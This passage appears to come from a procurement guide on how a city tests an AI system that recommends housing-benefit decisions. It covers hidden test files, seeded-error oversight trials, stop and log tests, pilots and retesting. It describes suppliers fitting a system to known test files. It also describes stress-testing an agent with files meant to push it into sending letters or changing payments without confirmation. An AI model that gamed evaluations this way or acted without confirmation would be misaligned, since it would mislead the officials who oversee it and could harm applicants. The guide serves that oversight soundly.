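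If a supplier has trained or adjusted its system on the test files, a good score mainly shows that the system fits those files. M-25-21 encourages agencies to check for this. The simplest check is to split one pool of files at random, give the supplier half, and keep the other half hidden. Suppose the system gets 192 of 200 right on the files the supplier has had for a month, but only 176 of 200 on the hidden ones. The gap is eight percentage points, and chance would rarely produce one larger than about five.

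The city can also alter files that the supplier may have seen. If it raises an applicant's income enough that the correct decision changes from approval to refusal, a system that has memorized the old answer will still recommend approval.

Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 private. A city could similarly give all bidders 40 sample files to show what its paperwork looks like. It should treat any file that has passed through a supplier's servers as known to that supplier. A contract can forbid the supplier to keep test files or train on them, but the city can do little to check, so it needs fresh files for the acceptance test.

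A supplier can make a system look better than it would in daily use, without showing anything false, by choosing clean scans, turning up the effort setting and having its best trainer run the demonstration. The city can judge the system more fairly if a caseworker operates it and brings files that morning, including a blurred payslip, a bank statement with a missing page, and an application that calls for a partial award. She should also override at least one recommendation and read the resulting letter. M-25-22 also recommends demonstrations under conditions close to real use, including on the agency's own network.

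The city should save every output from the demonstration and rerun the same files after delivery. If the delivered system does clearly worse, the city has evidence that it did not receive the product it chose.

### Screens, controls and logs

The comprehension test needs only the draft instructions and a few screens, so the city can run it well before awarding the contract. Caseworkers read both for as long as they would in practice, then answer questions that have a right answer, such as what fact led to this recommendation, what "150 of the last 200" refers to, which of four applications they should not use the system for, and what they would do next. One question should be about something the screen does not show, to find out whether people invent an answer. The city learns little from asking whether the explanation is clear, because people can find a wrong explanation clear.

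Eight people are enough to find common misunderstandings. If 30% of caseworkers would misread a label, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the eight will misread it. The city should ask each person who answers wrongly what they thought the screen meant, because a supplier can often fix a misleading label before delivery.

The contract already describes the override test. For the stop test, a manager picks a moment when 40 test files are in progress and asks whoever is on duty to stop the system. The person who set the system up should not be in the room. The city measures the time from the request to the last automatic output, then checks that caseworkers can open all 40 files and that approved payments still go out. The test also covers restarting, because a system can lose files or send the same letter twice when it comes back.

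The city should then practise a bulk reversal. For example, it could pretend that the system has misread every statement from one bank. Staff would have to find and reopen all the affected test files, and the city would compare their list of files with its own.

For the log test, someone outside the project picks ten decisions, and an auditor who did not see them reconstructs from the log what the caseworker saw and did. The city compares the reconstruction with screenshots taken at the time. Even a perfect result is weak evidence about the other decisions. If 26% of all log entries were defective, ten random entries would still all be clean about one time in 20. Ruling out a defect rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 randomly chosen entries, all of them clean. A program should therefore check all entries for missing fields, while the auditor tests whether the complete ones make sense.

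### The seeded-error trial

The fifth test measures oversight most directly, since it counts how many of the system's errors staff correct. Suppose the city's eight caseworkers and four colleagues who cover for absences take part. Each has six hours to decide 30 files with recommendations from the system, five of which are wrong. They know that some recommendations are wrong, but not how many. The trial uses fewer files per person than the 60-file assessment of individual overseers because it measures the office's performance as a group.

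Where possible, the errors should be ones the system made on the city's own cases, complete with its own explanation. An invented error may be easier to spot because the reasons on the screen don't fit it. The five errors should also range from easy to hard. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Error in the recommendation | Caseworkers who corrected it |
|---|---|
| The system misread the rent | 12 of 12 |
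| It took a weekly wage for a monthly one | 12 of 12 |
| The page it cited does not support its reason | 12 of 12 |
| It did not notice a missing page in the bank statement | 11 of 12 |
| It misapplied the rule on shared households | 7 of 12 |

That makes 54 of 60, or 90%, so the system passes. But the average hides a weakness in the last row, so the city should set a separate minimum for the errors that would harm applicants most.

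The result is also less certain than it looks. If all 60 results were independent, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 80% to 95%. But results from the same person tend to resemble each other, because a careful caseworker is careful on every file. Statisticians correct for this by reducing the sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of results, *m* the number per person, and ρ the correlation between results from the same person. With 60 results, five per person and a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is 60 / 1.8, or about 33, and the interval widens to about 75–96%. To be similarly confident that the true rate is at least 80%, the city would need 57 corrections instead of 54.

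Adding people helps more than adding errors. Giving the same 12 people ten errors each would raise the effective size from 33 to 43, while giving 24 people five errors each would raise it to 67. With 12 people and a correlation of 0.2, the effective size cannot exceed 60, however many files they read. A small city could add people by inviting caseworkers from a neighbouring city that is considering the same product.

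The interval also depends on the errors being typical of those the system makes. If the city picked easy ones, statistics can't correct for that.

The trial also has to measure how often staff reject correct recommendations. The 12 caseworkers saw 300 correct recommendations. If they rejected 15 of them, the rejection rate is 5%, and by the decision-accuracy formula their decisions are still clearly more accurate than the system's alone.

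Whether the system improves on the caseworkers is a separate question, and answering it requires a comparison without AI. The city prepares two sets of 30 files, each with five wrong recommendations. Six caseworkers decide the first set with the system and the second without it, and the other six do the reverse. Half of each group starts without the system, so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally. The results might look like this:

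| Files | Right decisions with the system | Right decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| System wrong (60) | 54 | 56 |
| System right (300) | 285 | 264 |
| All (360) | 339 | 320 |

The system helps overall. On the files it got wrong, caseworkers did slightly worse with it than without it, though a difference of two could easily be due to chance. In ordinary work, where one recommendation in ten is wrong, caseworkers would at these rates make the right decision 94.5% of the time with the system and 88.5% without it. If the city followed every recommendation, 90% of decisions would be right.

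The comparison also helps determine who should fix a failure. If caseworkers without the system decided 11 of the 12 shared-household cases correctly, the recommendation or the screen probably misled those who used it, and the supplier should change it. If they got only eight right, most of the problem is that caseworkers don't know the rule well enough, and the city has to train them. The contract should specify what happens in each situation, because otherwise a supplier can blame any failed trial on the buyer's staff.

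The unaided half takes 120 hours at 20 minutes per file. A city that can't spare that time could instead use the results from the baseline test its caseworkers took before they saw the system, as long as the files were similar.

### What a trial misses, and what a pilot adds

Caseworkers who know they are in a trial will probably check more carefully than they do in their normal work. The trial also includes more errors than usual, in one of every six files. The city should therefore treat the result as the best its staff are likely to do, and set the pass mark high enough to allow for some decline.

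Published research gives buyers and auditors little evidence of how oversight works in daily use. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most empirical studies of oversight use controlled and mostly artificial checking tasks, and researchers have only begun to look at how people oversee AI systems in their real work. The three-month study by Faas and colleagues is an exception. Tutors in that study complained about repetitive work, which a one-day trial could not have detected.

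A pilot shows some of this decline. The housing-benefit city could give two caseworkers 40 real applications a day for four weeks while the others work as before. Tenants could lose money if a wrong refusal went out, so a second caseworker decides every proposed refusal without seeing the recommendation or her colleague's decision. If 12 of the 40 are refusals, this takes four hours a day. These second decisions also give the city about 240 comparisons by the end of the month. The city should look at the trend as well as the average, because if caseworkers spend 12 minutes per file in the first week and five in the fourth, the average will hide a problem that is still growing.

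Four weeks is too short to show how staff behave after a year, and a longer pilot has its own cost. By the end of it, the city has trained staff, connected its registers and perhaps announced a success, so refusing the system has become awkward. The city can make refusal easier by deciding three things beforehand:

- the results that would lead it to reject the system, and the date of the decision
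- who decides, which should not be the manager who championed the purchase
- how it would continue without the system, for example by asking the second-placed bidder to keep its offer open until the pilot ends

Agents, which choose their own steps, are harder to test in advance. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the action sequences and failures of a flexible agent before deployment, and that thorough testing of multi-step behaviour costs more than most buyers can afford. A buyer can still test the limits placed on the agent. The city could give it 100 test files designed to prompt it to send a letter or change a payment without confirmation, and require it to stop every time. Passing this test wouldn't prove that the agent makes good choices within those limits, so the city would still need people to supervise it in use.

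### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of the system, used by particular staff on particular cases. Any of these can change, sometimes without anyone at the city noticing. Shortly before Kelly and colleagues ran their tests, Google withdrew one of the models they had used to prepare the questions and redirected requests for it to its successor. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* found that the version behind the Grok chatbot on X changed while the way users reached it stayed the same.

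OMB's M-25-21 contains a useful definition for a contract. It describes a "significant modification" as an update to the system, or to the conditions of its use, that alters its impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. Under this definition, a change in the office can call for a new assessment even if the software stays the same. The city could agree on these triggers:

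| Trigger | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, effort setting or instructions | Own cases on fresh files, and the seeded-error trial if more than 5% of recommendations change |
| New screen, explanations or override form | Comprehension and override |
| New hosting, log format or connection to other software | Stop and logs |
| New benefit rules or forms, or a new group of applicants | Own cases and seeded errors |
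| Fewer caseworkers or more applications | Seeded errors |
| Fewer overrides or more successful appeals, without an obvious reason | Own cases and seeded errors |
| Six months without any of these | Own cases, with 50 fresh files |

Under this rule, an update that changed 35 of 500 recommendations (7%) would require a new seeded-error trial. M-25-22 requires contracts to let agencies monitor and evaluate systems regularly, for example every three or six months. It also encourages agencies to make suppliers meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or go back to the old version if the new one fails.

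The city can detect unannounced changes by running the same 50 files every week and comparing the recommendations. If the consistency test showed that one or two recommendations normally vary from run to run, eight changes in a week are a reason to call the supplier. The supplier soon becomes familiar with these files, so the city should not use them to measure accuracy.
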